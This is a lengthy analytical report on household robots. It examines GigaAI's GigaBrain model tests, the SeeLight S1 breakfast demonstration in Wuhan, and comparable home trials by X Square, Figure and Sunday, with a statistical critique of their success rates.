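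GigaBrain-0.7 divides the training into two phases. The model first learns from a fixed set of successful and failed attempts, giving more weight to the parts that made progress. The robot then attempts the chore again, and a person corrects it only when it gets into difficulty. These methods produced large gains in GigaAI's own tests. The company has promised a separate report on how its operators decide when to intervene. The timing matters because an operator who steps in too early prevents the robot from recovering on its own.

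RAMP dates from February 2026, so GigaAI could have used it in the model apartment. If it did, the thousand runs per step might be a mix of demonstrations, unaided attempts and corrected attempts. That would fit Wu's wording, which suggests repeated polishing. But neither Wu nor Shen and Du describe the training in enough detail to confirm it.

### From one apartment to the next

A month of training in one apartment can teach a robot things that are true only there. If the microwave is always to the right of a window, the robot may learn to find it by the window. Nobody would notice until the robot moved to a kitchen with the window in a different place.

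Ye, Wang and colleagues studied small versions of this problem. They used 50 recordings of white garments to train a robot to fold clothes, then tested it on ten garments, nine of them in other colours and patterns. They also taught a robot to clear a table with the bowls in one arrangement, then tested it on nine new arrangements. They ran a similar test with eight new camera angles. Robots trained only on the original recordings coped poorly with the changes. Adding generated variations to the training data made them far more reliable.

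These results are encouraging for a robot that has to work in a new home, but each test changed only one thing. A new apartment changes the colours, the positions of objects and the camera's view of the counter all at once. Ye, Sun and colleagues found that GigaBrain-0.7 also had more trouble when the objects, the scene and the task changed together.

Appliances are probably the biggest obstacle in a new home. The S1 can map the home by itself, but the map doesn't show that the microwave opens with a button or has a touch-panel timer. If the robot has practised only with handles and dials, it may need new demonstrations. Zhou Jiaqi reports that Sunday's Memo robot needed no extra training for any of its 20 homes, but it only had to fold clothes, which vary less from home to home.

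Other companies have had the same problem. Shen Luyi, co-founder of the home-robot company 未来不远, says in *WAIC观察｜机器人进家* (胡, 2026) that a robot's early training may cover only some of the situations in a home.

If every household needed a month of training, the planned trial would require 100 months of work. The Hubei centre had just over 30 trainers in December 2025, so even if they all worked only on the trial, one per home, they would need more than three months. GigaAI must therefore expect later homes to take much less time than the model apartment. Training in several kitchens first would help, because the robot could learn what microwaves have in common. In its promotional text on China.com, GigaAI says that furniture malls offer varied data with fewer privacy problems, and that experience there will help its world model. But showroom appliances may not be plugged in, and the robot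 would find no dirty dishes there to practise on.

### What learning through daily use would require

Zhu claims that the S1 keeps learning through use, but it would get little practice in a single home. If a family orders one breakfast a day, the robot can practise most of the steps only once a day, and a thousand runs would take nearly three years. A hundred homes could supply that many runs in ten days, so GigaAI has a strong reason to combine their recordings, even though the kitchens would differ.

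Failures would be rarer still. If the robot gets the dish out of the microwave 95% of the time, one home produces a useful failure about once every 20 days. The robot also has to recognise the failure. A dropped dish is obvious on camera, but someone in the family would have to tell the robot if breakfast was cold.

Corrections are the hardest part of the training to do in a home. In GigaAI's experiments, an operator takes control and shows the robot the right movement, but most families won't have the equipment or skill to do this. A remote operator could help, but would need to see into the kitchen. Without corrections, the robot could still learn which of its own attempts worked, but it might never discover a movement it had not tried.

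Retraining needs powerful computers. For each task in its tests, GigaBrain-0.5 went through 20,000 rounds of post-training, with 256 examples per round. A home robot's computer is unlikely to do that in a reasonable time, so the recordings would probably have to leave the home. Hu reports that some robotics companies promise that data such as a home's layout and its owners' habits will be stored and processed on the device. Keeping all of a robot's recordings on the device would protect the family's privacy better, but the other 99 robots couldn't learn from its mistakes.

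GigaAI would also have to test every new version before releasing it. Extra training on microwave doors can make a robot worse at folding shirts, and an update would spread that problem to all 100 homes overnight.

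## Controlled experiments with the maker's models on household tasks

GigaAI has published tests of three generations of its software on real robots, and the latest set includes two chores similar to those in Wuhan. The Maker H01, running GigaBrain-0.7, succeeded in 85% of attempts at preparing and heating food and 100% of attempts at cleaning up and washing dishes. None of the tests used the SeeLight S1. The H01 is the closest substitute. It looks similar and also moves on wheels and has seven joints in each arm, according to Chipsilicon's *Maker H01*, a page on a robotics website.

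### Heating food and cleaning up dishes

Ye, Sun and colleagues compared GigaBrain-0.7 with four other models: π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, G0.5 from Galaxea, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and GigaAI's older GigaBrain-0.1. They trained each model on demonstrations of the task, recorded on the type of robot that would perform it. They typically ran 10 to 20 attempts per task and counted a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

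| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | π0.5 | GigaBrain-0.1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and heating food | 85.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Cleaning up and washing dishes | 100.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Storing household items | 91.7% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Arranging tableware | 75.6% | 51.1% | 45.6% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Kneading play dough | 79.2% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
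| Sweeping up rice | 45.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Sorting cubes | 41.7% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 74.1% | 45.2% | 43.2% | 32.8% | 8.3% |

The 85% for heating food probably means 17 successes in 20 attempts, since no smaller number of attempts in the stated range gives that figure. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be from about 62% to 97%. The dish scores are all multiples of ten, so the H01 probably did that chore 10 or 20 times. With a perfect score, the true rate could still be as low as 74% after 10 attempts, or 86% after 20.

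Some of the other scores don't fit the stated rule. For example, 10 to 20 pass-or-fail attempts can't produce the 75.6% score for arranging tableware. GigaAI either ran many more attempts at that task or gave credit for individual items. If it also gave partial credit for heating food, the H01 may have finished the whole job in less than 85% of attempts.

If the heating task had the same twelve steps as reheating the wings, and the steps failed independently, the robot would have to get each step right 98.7% of the time to complete the whole task 85% of the time.

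Ye, Sun and colleagues give no times for either chore, so readers can't compare the H01's pace with the eight minutes in Wuhan. They also don't list the steps or describe the kitchen. The robot may have worked with the same appliance and dishes as in its demonstrations, which would make the test more like the model apartment than a new customer's home.

### The advantage of a familiar robot

GigaBrain-0.7's lead over π0.5 in these two chores is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally reliable, a gap as large as 85% against 50%, with 20 attempts each, would appear in about 4% of comparisons. For the dishes, a gap as large as 100% against 40%, with ten attempts each, would appear in about 1%.

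But GigaAI's model had an advantage in the comparison on the H01. GigaBrain-0.7 had learned from about 867,000 recordings of that robot before any task-specific training. π0.5 is older than the H01, so it had to learn how the robot moves from the task demonstrations alone.

Five tasks appear in the tests on both the H01 and the AgileX PiPER, the pair of tabletop arms. On these tasks, GigaBrain-0.7's average was 8 points higher than π0.5's on the PiPER (85% to 77%) and 22 points higher on the H01 (67% to 45%). Much of GigaBrain-0.7's advantage on the H01 may therefore come from its experience with that robot. The S1 would benefit from that experience only as far as its body resembles the H01's.

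GigaBrain-0.7 also did worse on the H01 than on the PiPER, despite the many recordings. Its cube-sorting score fell from 95% to 42%. The H01 is a humanoid with a head and waist as well as arms, and its cameras view the table from a different position, so small errors can arise in more ways.

### Following instructions

Six shorter tasks tested whether the robot could act on a particular word, such as a colour or "left". An attempt failed if the robot handled the wrong object. After training for these tasks, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 91.5% on the PiPER, against 88.8% for π0.5. On the H01 it averaged 84.2%, against 75.2%.

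| Task | What the robot had to distinguish | GigaBrain-0.7, PiPER | GigaBrain-0.7, H01 | π0.5, H01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a button | Colour | 100.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Pick up a spoon | Colour | 100.0% | 56.3% | 34.4% |
| Move a bowl | Object | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Move tableware | Object | 88.9% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Move a fork | Direction | 85.0% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Move a wooden block | Direction | 80.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

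The H01 picked up the right spoon slightly more than half the time. It pushed the right-coloured button every time, and the PiPER picked up the right spoon every time, so the model probably understood the colour words. The H01 more likely had trouble seeing or gripping a thin spoon. The success rate alone can't confirm this, because dropping the right spoon and lifting the wrong one both count as failures.

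These results support the claim that GigaAI's robots can respond to the details of a request. But the requests in the experiments were much simpler than Wu's, which combined two jobs in one sentence and left the robot to work out the steps. They were also written, so the experiments didn't test speech recognition.

### Chores without task-specific training

GigaAI also tested GigaBrain-0.7 after pretraining, with no extra training for the task. This is closer to what would happen if a family asked for a chore that the developers had not prepared the robot for. Some tests used familiar conditions, and others used new objects, layouts or combinations of actions.

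| Robot | Conditions | Scores on the three tasks, lowest first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiPER | Familiar | 40%, 70%, 80% | 63.3% |
| PiPER | New | 0%, 20%, 60% | 26.7% |
| Maker H01 | Familiar | 40%, 55%, 80% | 58.3% |
| Maker H01 | New | 0%, 10%, 30% | 13.3% |

The H01's familiar tasks were folding crumpled clothes, tidying a couch and throwing away rubbish. Its new tasks were folding clothes, sorting items and heating food in a microwave. It succeeded at microwave heating in at most 30% of attempts, compared with 85% for preparing and heating food after task-specific training. The two tasks may have differed in length and difficulty, but the training probably accounts for much of the gap.

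In one successful run, the H01 followed an instruction to pick up grapes in a new scene, although grapes appeared in none of its recordings. This shows the model can sometimes combine old skills in a new way, but the 13% average is a better guide to how often a longer chore would work.

More robot data seems to help most with the harder chores. As Ye, Sun and colleagues increased the amount of data, fruit handling improved steadily and folding crumpled clothes improved much more sharply. Adding recordings from hand-held grippers and first-person videos to 3,000 hours of robot data also helped, and the benefit remained after task-specific training.

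### What goal images and progress estimates add

System 3 is the world model that supplies goal images and progress signals. To measure how much it helps, Ye, Sun and colleagues compared versions of GigaBrain-0.7 with and without each signal.

| Task and robot | Measure | Neither | Goal image only | Progress only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes, PiPER | Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
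| | Task score | 68.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| | Time | 107 s | 83 s | 79 s | 75 s |
| Wrapping a gift, PiPER-X | Success rate | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| | Task score | 61.1% | 71.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| | Time | No successes | 65 s | 60 s | 55 s |
| Sorting cubes, Maker H01 | Success rate | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% |

The task score gives credit for partial progress, so it can be high even when the robot doesn't complete the chore. Without System 3, the robot averaged 61% on gift wrapping but never finished. Also without System 3, it finished folding clothes every time but scored only 68%, so a perfect success rate doesn't mean the robot did the chore well.

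The evidence is strongest for gift wrapping, where both signals together raised success from 0% to 80%. On the H01, success at cube sorting rose only from 40% to 55%. If there were 20 attempts, that is a difference of three successes, which chance could easily produce. The average task score rose more clearly, from 55.0% to 87.5%. None of the three tasks involved food or an appliance, so it is unknown how much the signals would help a robot microwave breakfast.

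The H01 scored 41.7% on cube sorting in the main comparison, close to the 40% it scored here without System 3. GigaAI may have left System 3 out of the main comparison, in which case adding it could raise the 85% for heating food. The two cube-sorting figures could also be close by chance.

These are also the only household-style tests of GigaBrain-0.7 with published times. The PiPER folded clothes in 75 seconds, far faster than the robots in the media reports that Shen and Du mention. But the PiPER works at a table with the clothes in front of it, while the S1 also had to fetch them from a dryer.

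With the earlier GigaBrain-0.5M*, Wang and colleagues found that a world model estimated progress on a task better when it also predicted future images. They measured how well the estimates put moments of a task in order of progress, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model that predicted only progress scored 0.73. The one that also predicted images scored 0.80, but took 0.25 seconds per frame instead of 0.11.

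The design of System 1 also traded speed for ability. The chosen version folded a shirt in 30% of early tests. A simpler version, whose action expert used only the final layer of the vision-language network, took a third of the time per calculation but never folded one. If the S1's on-board computer is slow, GigaAI can't switch to the faster design without losing ability.

### Gains from attempts and corrections

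The largest improvements came when robots learned from their own attempts and from human corrections. GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 30% on four difficult tasks after learning from demonstrations alone. Training on a fixed set of its own attempts raised this to 57.5%. After further attempts with human corrections, it completed all four tasks every time.

One of the four tasks was packing a gift box, where the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The others were industrial jobs. In one of them, the H01 installed a bearing in 20% of attempts at first and 100% at the end. All the scores are multiples of ten, so there may have been only ten attempts per task at each stage. Even so, the rise from 20% is too large to be a fluke, and it makes it plausible that a month of practice in one apartment could get a difficult chore working.

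Wang and colleagues reported similar gains with RAMP, the training method behind GigaBrain-0.5M*. RAMP reached "near-perfect" success at folding laundry, packing boxes and making espresso. On the boxes and espresso, it scored about 30 points higher than RECAP, a comparable method from Physical Intelligence that doesn't use predicted future images. The paper's claim that the robot worked "without failure" is based partly on videos of consecutive runs, which are weaker evidence than a published count of every attempt.

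World-model signals helped more when one model had to learn several tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a single model on table clearing, laundry folding, a paper-towel task and box packing. The signals raised its success at box packing by up to 30 points.

### Results from earlier versions

The earlier papers cover more household tasks, mainly on the PiPER and the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms. Ye, Wang and colleagues compared GigaBrain-0 with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Wang and colleagues compared GigaBrain-0.5 with π0.5 as well. Both teams trained the models for each task before testing them.

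| Task | GigaBrain-0 | GigaBrain-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | G1, 30 points ahead of π0 | PiPER, above 80%, 5 points ahead of π0.5 |
| Clearing a table | PiPER, ahead of π0 | G1, ahead of π0.5 |
| Preparing juice | G1, ahead of π0 | G1, 100%, against 90% for GigaBrain-0 |
| Preparing paper towels | PiPER, 10 points ahead of π0 | PiPER, above 80%, 15 points ahead of π0.5 |
| Moving or collecting laundry | PiPER, 10 points ahead of π0 | G1, above 80%, 10 points ahead of π0.5 |
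| Making espresso | Not tested | PiPER, 20 points ahead of π0.5 |

Neither paper gives the number of attempts behind these comparisons. A lead of 5 percentage points could come from one extra success in 20 attempts, so the laundry-folding result doesn't establish that GigaBrain-0.5 was better than π0.5. Of the tasks tested, juice preparation is the closest to making breakfast. The G1 scooped powder, added water from a dispenser and stirred, which takes several steps in order but no oven or microwave.

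The small version of GigaBrain-0 for on-board computers matched π0's 80% success rate at clearing tables with the G1. A home robot may therefore not need a large computer for a chore it has practised, although this version was trained on 1,000 recordings of table clearing.

GigaBrain-0's tests with new garments, layouts and camera angles provide the clearest evidence of how changes in a home affect performance. The robot made five attempts under each condition.

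| What changed | Conditions tested | Attempts | Best success rate with generated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and pattern of garments | 10 garments, 9 of them new | 50 | Above 80% |
| Position of bowls on the table | 10 layouts, 9 of them new | 50 | Above 90% |
| Camera angle | 9 angles, 8 of them new | 45 | Above 80% |

Each average includes one familiar condition, but this makes little difference. Even if the robot folded the familiar white garment all five times, it must have folded the new garments successfully at least 80% of the time.

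Folding succeeded nearly 70% of the time when half of the training examples came from the world model, and more than 80% only when that share reached 75% to 90%. These rates are much higher than GigaBrain-0.7's 13% in new conditions on the H01, although GigaBrain-0 is the older model. This is probably mainly because GigaBrain-0 had been trained on the chore itself and was tested with only one kind of change at a time.

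### RoboChallenge and other outside tests

RoboChallenge is the only test of a GigaBrain model on physical robots outside GigaAI's own laboratories. It runs submitted models on about 20 robot arms of four types, using a standard set of 30 tasks called Table30. Wang and colleagues report that GigaBrain-0.1 completed 51.67% of attempts, compared with 42.67% for π0.5. These percentages match 155 and 128 successes in 300 attempts, ten per task.

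GigaBrain-0.1 ranked first on RoboChallenge on 9 February 2026. Three days later, China Optics Valley's *OVC's 'Robot Brain' ranks second globally on RoboChallenge platform* (2026) put it second, probably because another model had overtaken it. The notice credits the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre as a co-developer and lists stacking bowls, putting a pen in a box and watering plants among the tasks that the robots did well. The S1 also waters plants in its promotional video, but the RoboChallenge task uses an arm fixed to a bench, which doesn't have to carry a full watering can across a living room.

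The February ranking is weak evidence of GigaAI's position in December. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival model, explains that RoboChallenge has two tracks. In the specialist track, developers train a separate model for each of the 30 tasks. In the generalist track, one model has to handle every task for a given robot, which is closer to what a household needs. By June, Qwen-RobotManip had reached 45% in the generalist track, ahead of DM0 at 37%. Wang and colleagues don't name the track for GigaBrain-0.1, so its 51.67% isn't directly comparable with these scores.

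The organisers have since produced a second version of the benchmark, Table30 V2. The paper about it appears in the Computer Vision Foundation's *GigaBrain Challenge 2026* (2026), a list of papers from a workshop named after GigaAI's models. GigaAI's *GigaBrain Challenge 2026* (2026) also included a RoboChallenge track in its competition. The benchmark and the company therefore have some ties, though this is no evidence that anyone adjusted the scores.

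GigaBrain-0.1 beat π0.5 by 9 points on RoboChallenge, but in GigaAI's own later tests on the PiPER, it averaged 64.8% on the longer tasks, against 76.6% for π0.5. Rankings like these depend heavily on the tasks and robots, so first place on one benchmark doesn't show which model would make breakfast more reliably.

Ye, Sun and colleagues tested GigaBrain-0.7 on three simulated benchmarks instead. The most relevant is EBench, which includes long chores and tasks that require moving around. GigaBrain-0.7 completed 33.3% of the EBench tasks, compared with 28.1% for π0.5. Simulated results may not match performance on real robots, but a success rate of one in three suggests that long, mobile tasks remain difficult for the model.

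Other developers' models also perform poorly on humanoids. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a set of real-robot tests from November, compared five models, including G0.5. On each of three types of robot arm, the best model's average rate of full success was between 82% and 94%. On a humanoid, all five scored 0%, although they made some progress on the tasks. These results suggest that a good score on tabletop arms is a poor guide to how a robot like the S1 would perform. They don't contradict the 74% average on the H01, because the tasks differed from GigaAI's.

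### The tests beside the chores in Wuhan

The table pairs each chore reported in Wuhan with the closest test. "Trained" means the model was trained on that task before the test.

| Chore in Wuhan | Closest test | Robot and model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bread | Storing household items, trained | H01, GigaBrain-0.7 | 92% |
| Reheating chicken wings | Preparing and heating food, trained | H01, GigaBrain-0.7 | 85% |
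| | The same test with the older model | H01, GigaBrain-0.1 | 40% |
| | Microwave heating in new conditions, not trained | H01, GigaBrain-0.7 | At most 30% |
| Clearing the table, loading the dishwasher | Cleaning up and washing dishes, trained | H01, GigaBrain-0.7 | 100% |
| | The same test with the older model | H01, GigaBrain-0.1 | 50% |
| Folding clothes | Folding clothes, trained | PiPER, GigaBrain-0.7 | 100% |
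| | Folding clothes in new conditions, not trained | H01, GigaBrain-0.7 | At most 30% |
| Emptying the dryer | Collecting laundry, trained | G1, GigaBrain-0.5 | Above 80% |
| Putting clothes in a wardrobe | No close match | | |

The results make the breakfast on 5 June quite believable. A robot similar to the S1, running software from the same company, heated food successfully most of the time after practising the task. The S1 had practised for weeks in the apartment where Wu saw it, so the results after practice are the better comparison for that visit.

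The software version could greatly affect the S1's reliability. If the S1 ran something like GigaBrain-0.7 and performed as well as the H01, it would fail about once a week at making a daily hot breakfast. With the reliability of GigaBrain-0.1, it would fail about four times a week. Wu's single visit isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. More practice on site could also have made the S1 more reliable than either estimate.

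The dish test may not have involved a dishwasher. Ye, Sun and colleagues call the task "dish cleanup and washing", which could mean loading a machine, rinsing plates in a sink or putting them in a basin. The 100% result is therefore better evidence that the robot can handle dishes than that it can fit them into a rack.

The most important missing test is whether a robot that has learned a chore in one kitchen can do it in another. The 85% figure comes from a robot trained for the task, with no stated change of kitchen. The figure of at most 30% for microwave heating comes from new conditions without that training. An S1 in the planned trial would be between these two cases, because it would arrive trained to heat food but not to open that family's microwave.

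Outside researchers could run part of this test with the base model that GigaAI has put online, though without System 3. They would need to record their own demonstrations, since the public version has not been trained for particular chores. They could train the robot in one kitchen and count its successes in ten others, each with a different microwave.

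## Comparable robots in occupied homes

X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, sends its robots into customers' homes through a cleaning service that it runs with 58.com, an online platform for local services. For 149 yuan (about $22), a cleaner, a robot and an engineer come for three hours. Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* reports that about 200 households have tried the service since March 2026, and that the tests are in Beijing and Shenzhen. Because people live in these homes, the robot has to deal with mess that nobody arranged.

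### A cleaner, a robot and an engineer

In *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, Liang (梁, 2026) describes the 149 yuan as the price of a full cleaning by a person. The robot does the jobs it can manage, while the engineer provides support and looks after safety. If a customer refuses the robot, it stays switched off.

The robot picks up rubbish and folds clothes. It can recognise mess in real time but still has trouble with basic dexterity. Lin Meiqiong, a 56-year-old cleaner who works beside one in Beijing, told Euronews that it makes the job slightly easier but needs close human help.

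Liang says the robot may put slippers in the kitchen, stop halfway through wiping a table, or need help from a remote operator, but doesn't count these failures. Putting slippers in the kitchen is an error of judgement, since the robot must have picked them up and carried them successfully. The remote help matters for judging autonomy because it means the engineer in the room isn't the only person who might step in. Neither Liang nor Euronews reports how often anyone steps in.

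X Square blames some of its robots' mistakes on the design of ordinary vision-language-action models. Such a model can copy the path of an arm wiping a table without learning why it should first push back a plate at the edge. In April 2026 the company released WALL-B, a single network trained on vision, language, movement and physical prediction together. The service had started a month earlier, so the first customers probably got a robot with older software. There are no figures on whether the new model made fewer mistakes in their homes.

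The service can hardly be profitable. If each of the 200 households booked once, it brought in about 30,000 yuan, less than a third of what GigaAI hopes a single S1 will cost to build. The World of Chinese's *Exit Stage Left* (2026) reports a joke on social media that the offer seemed a bargain until people realised it still took two human workers. X Square's engineers told Euronews that the service was meant to gather data. The company's chief executive, Wang Qian, told Liang that proving a source of revenue mattered less for now than showing customers a robot that could understand a job at home and do part of it.

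Two hundred three-hour visits would give at most 600 hours of recordings, about 3% of the real-robot data used for GigaBrain-0.7. The recordings are valuable because each visit brings different floors, lighting, furniture and ways of giving instructions. The failures can also show whether the robot needs a new sensor or can't make a certain movement.

### Four books in five minutes

Shen and Du report that robots from housekeeping services, not the S1, took more than five minutes to tidy four books and often more than ten minutes to fold one garment. They attribute these times only to "some media reports" and don't name the reports, the companies or the robots, so the figures can't be traced beyond their article.

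X Square's robot is the most likely candidate. By early June its service had been running for about three months and had attracted wide attention. The robot's jobs included folding clothes. But neither Liang nor Euronews gives these timings, and Shen and Du may have combined reports on several services.

The figures work out to at least 75 seconds per book. At ten minutes per garment, a robot that did nothing else could fold at most 18 in a three-hour visit. The reporters may have picked the slowest moments, although the word "often" suggests that the slow folding happened more than once.

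### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

Figure published much better results in September 2026. Its chief executive announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was running its robots there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The robots were Figure 03s, two-legged humanoids that used a new model called Helix 2.5.

It is unclear whether anybody lived in the homes during the tests. None of the accounts mentions residents, and GeekPark's (极客公园) *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says the homes in the video still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. The experiment therefore shows how the robot performs in unfamiliar rooms, but perhaps not around a family.

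Figure ran 140 attempts at each of three chores.

| Chore | Requirement for success | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and the edge of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the duvet flat | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

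Tencent Tech's (腾讯科技) *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, which summarises Figure's own technical account, says the robot got no credit for a partly finished chore. An attempt also failed if a person had to intervene for safety or the robot ran out of time. Each attempt began with a different arrangement of objects. ifanr's (爱范儿) *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the scorers didn't know which model was controlling the robot.

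The accounts don't divide the 183 failures into safety interventions, timeouts and unfinished chores. The difference would matter to a family, because a timeout is a nuisance, while a robot that someone has to stop may be dangerous. Fang and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleged that an older Figure 02 had malfunctioned during an internal test and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

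If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points. Attempts in the same home probably had similar results, which could widen the margin to as much as 18 points. It should be smaller than that, because Figure reports at least one success in every home.

Tidying toys had the lowest success rate partly because it involved the most objects. If success with one object didn't affect success with the next, a 40% success rate with 14 toys implies that the robot handled about 94% of toys correctly, and a 62% success rate with four towels implies about 89% of towels. By this measure, towels were harder to handle than toys, as one would expect, because they change shape in the gripper.

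The only published times come from Figure's video. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot clearing toys from a living room in about a minute and a half and folding four towels in a little over five minutes. If the room had the usual 13 to 15 toys, the robot took six or seven seconds per toy. It missed the last toy on its first try, then picked it up from another angle. A person handed it the basket, and Figure's rule on safety interventions may not cover that kind of help.

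At that pace, the 87 successful towel attempts alone would take more than seven hours, but the video lasts about four. The video can't include every attempt at normal speed, so the times may come from some of the robot's better runs.

### What the robot had learned beforehand

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", a term for doing something without training on that particular case. The homes, beds, towels and toys were new to the robot, but it had practised the chores elsewhere, and Figure used a separately trained version of the model for each chore. Before each attempt, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the objects hadn't appeared in the training data for that chore.

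Figure's test is close to the one missing from GigaAI's published experiments. Its rates of 40% to 67% fall between GigaBrain-0.7's rates of 85% for heating food after training and at most 30% for microwave heating in new conditions without training. An S1 trained in Wuhan might also fall in that range when it first entered a family's kitchen. The comparison is rough because the robots and chores differ, and none of Figure's chores involved food or an appliance.

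Most of the Figure robot's ability to do chores in new homes came from pretraining on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour. A second model, trained on the same chore data but without Index, succeeded in only about 9% of attempts. The benefit of Index is unlikely to come from a large share of recordings showing the test chores, because none of these chores made up more than 1.9% of the data.

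Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02. Helix 02 had learned a chore from data collected where the robot would work, much as the S1 did in the model apartment. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much chore data. If GigaAI can do the same, it won't need to train a robot for a month in each home.

More human data may improve the robot further. Figure trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the one before. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement, and Figure could forecast the largest model's error from those of the other three. But the accounts give success rates only with and without Index, so they don't show how many more beds the robot would make if the data doubled again.

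### The argument over 56%

A robot with these success rates would leave the bed badly made about two mornings a week and toys on the floor about four evenings a week. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Figure's competitor Sunday, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation (the ability to cope with new places and objects). According to GeekPark, Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that the results proved that Figure's approach of learning by imitation doesn't generalise, because a robot that generalises should work every time.

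Ensslen's standard is too strict for measuring progress. By that definition, a robot that succeeded in 99% of attempts in unfamiliar homes wouldn't generalise either, and the rise from 9% to 56% would not count as progress. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because a customer needs a robot to be reliable as well as adaptable. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre at a research institute in Shenzhen, told Gong that the result shows progress in generalisation but still needs independent verification, and that the robot is clearly not reliable enough for commercial use.

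Sunday's ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments without help, a success rate of 99.1%. GeekPark warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket to score one success. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's rate. However, GeekPark doesn't say where Sunday ran the test, and folding clothes at a familiar table is easier than folding them in an unfamiliar bedroom.

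The 20-home trial of Sunday's Memo robot is a closer comparison, but its 99.8% figure is the share of time the robot worked without teleoperation, not a success rate. If each of the 121 clothes-folding tasks took ten minutes, the remaining 0.2% would total nearly two and a half minutes, enough for an operator to step in and help with several garments.

### The Wuhan visit beside the home trials

The table compares the breakfast in Wuhan with the other robots. "Unknown" means that the accounts used here give no figure.

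| Robot and place | Speed | Autonomy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1, model apartment | Bread and reheated wings in under 8 minutes | Unknown | One success reported, rate unknown |
| X Square's robot, about 200 customers' homes | Unknown | Cleaner and engineer present, number of interventions unknown | Unknown |
| Unnamed robots in Shen and Du's article | Four books in over 5 minutes, one garment often in over 10 | Unknown | Sometimes spilled water, rate unknown |
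| Figure 03, 30 rented homes | Toys in about 1.5 minutes and four towels in just over 5, both from video; bed unknown | Any safety intervention counted as a failure, number unknown | Bed 67%, towels 62%, toys 40% |
| Sunday's Memo, 20 homes | Unknown | No teleoperation for 99.8% of task time | Unknown |

The S1 doesn't look slow compared with the other robots. It carried out about sixteen steps in under eight minutes, including microwave time, while the unnamed robots needed more than five minutes for four books. But the S1 had practised in that apartment for weeks, whereas Figure's robot worked in homes it had never entered before. Only Figure's row has success rates, so the table can't show which robot is the most reliable.

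### Why chores are hard for robots

Li Yonglu uses Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, to explain the difficulty. Playing Go or solving a mathematical problem can be easier for AI than grasping an object or folding clothes, which most people do without thinking. Moravec argued that humans inherited seeing and grasping from a very long line of animals, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people underestimate how much work the older skills involve.

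Go also suits a computer better than laundry does, because the rules are fixed, the board shows everything that matters, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. A crumpled shirt can take almost any shape, one sleeve may be out of sight, and practising with a real shirt takes time. Zhou Xinghao, whose company collects training data for robots, told The World of Chinese that a robot clearing a dirty bowl from a table has to allow for grease on the bowl, avoid the chopsticks beside it and keep leftover water from dripping on the floor. A robot that has learned to pick up a cup from one side can fail if the cup is turned round.

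Zhu instead says that dances and flips, many of which developers can train in simulation, depend mainly on the robot's "cerebellum", while housework depends on the "brain", because the robot has to understand a changing room and plan what to do in it. The failures reported from homes fit both explanations, since they include problems of physical skill, such as spilling water while reaching for a mug, and problems of understanding, such as putting slippers in the kitchen. Li adds that the robots' struggles have made people reconsider the value of domestic work.

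### Hotels first or homes first

Some developers conclude that robots should first learn in easier settings than occupied homes. Huang Qingqiu prefers to start in hotels and serviced flats because the work there is complex, comes up often and can supply data for further training. Wu Yuhan, a co-founder of Zeno Robotics (芝诺机器人), told Gong that the company is starting with hotels, laundries and care services, where the tasks are better defined. At an exhibition in Wuzhen in November, two of Zeno's wheeled robots spread a duvet together. When one lost its grip, the other paused until the first was ready.

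A hotel with 100 rooms may have 100 similar beds to make each day, while a family home has a few different ones. Hotel rooms are usually empty during cleaning, and staff can fix mistakes before a guest sees them. Shops have similar advantages. At a FamilyMart in Beijing, Galbot's G1 robot fetches drinks from refrigerators and takes sausages out of warming ovens, which is similar to the work in the Wuhan breakfast, but it struggles with bags of crisps.

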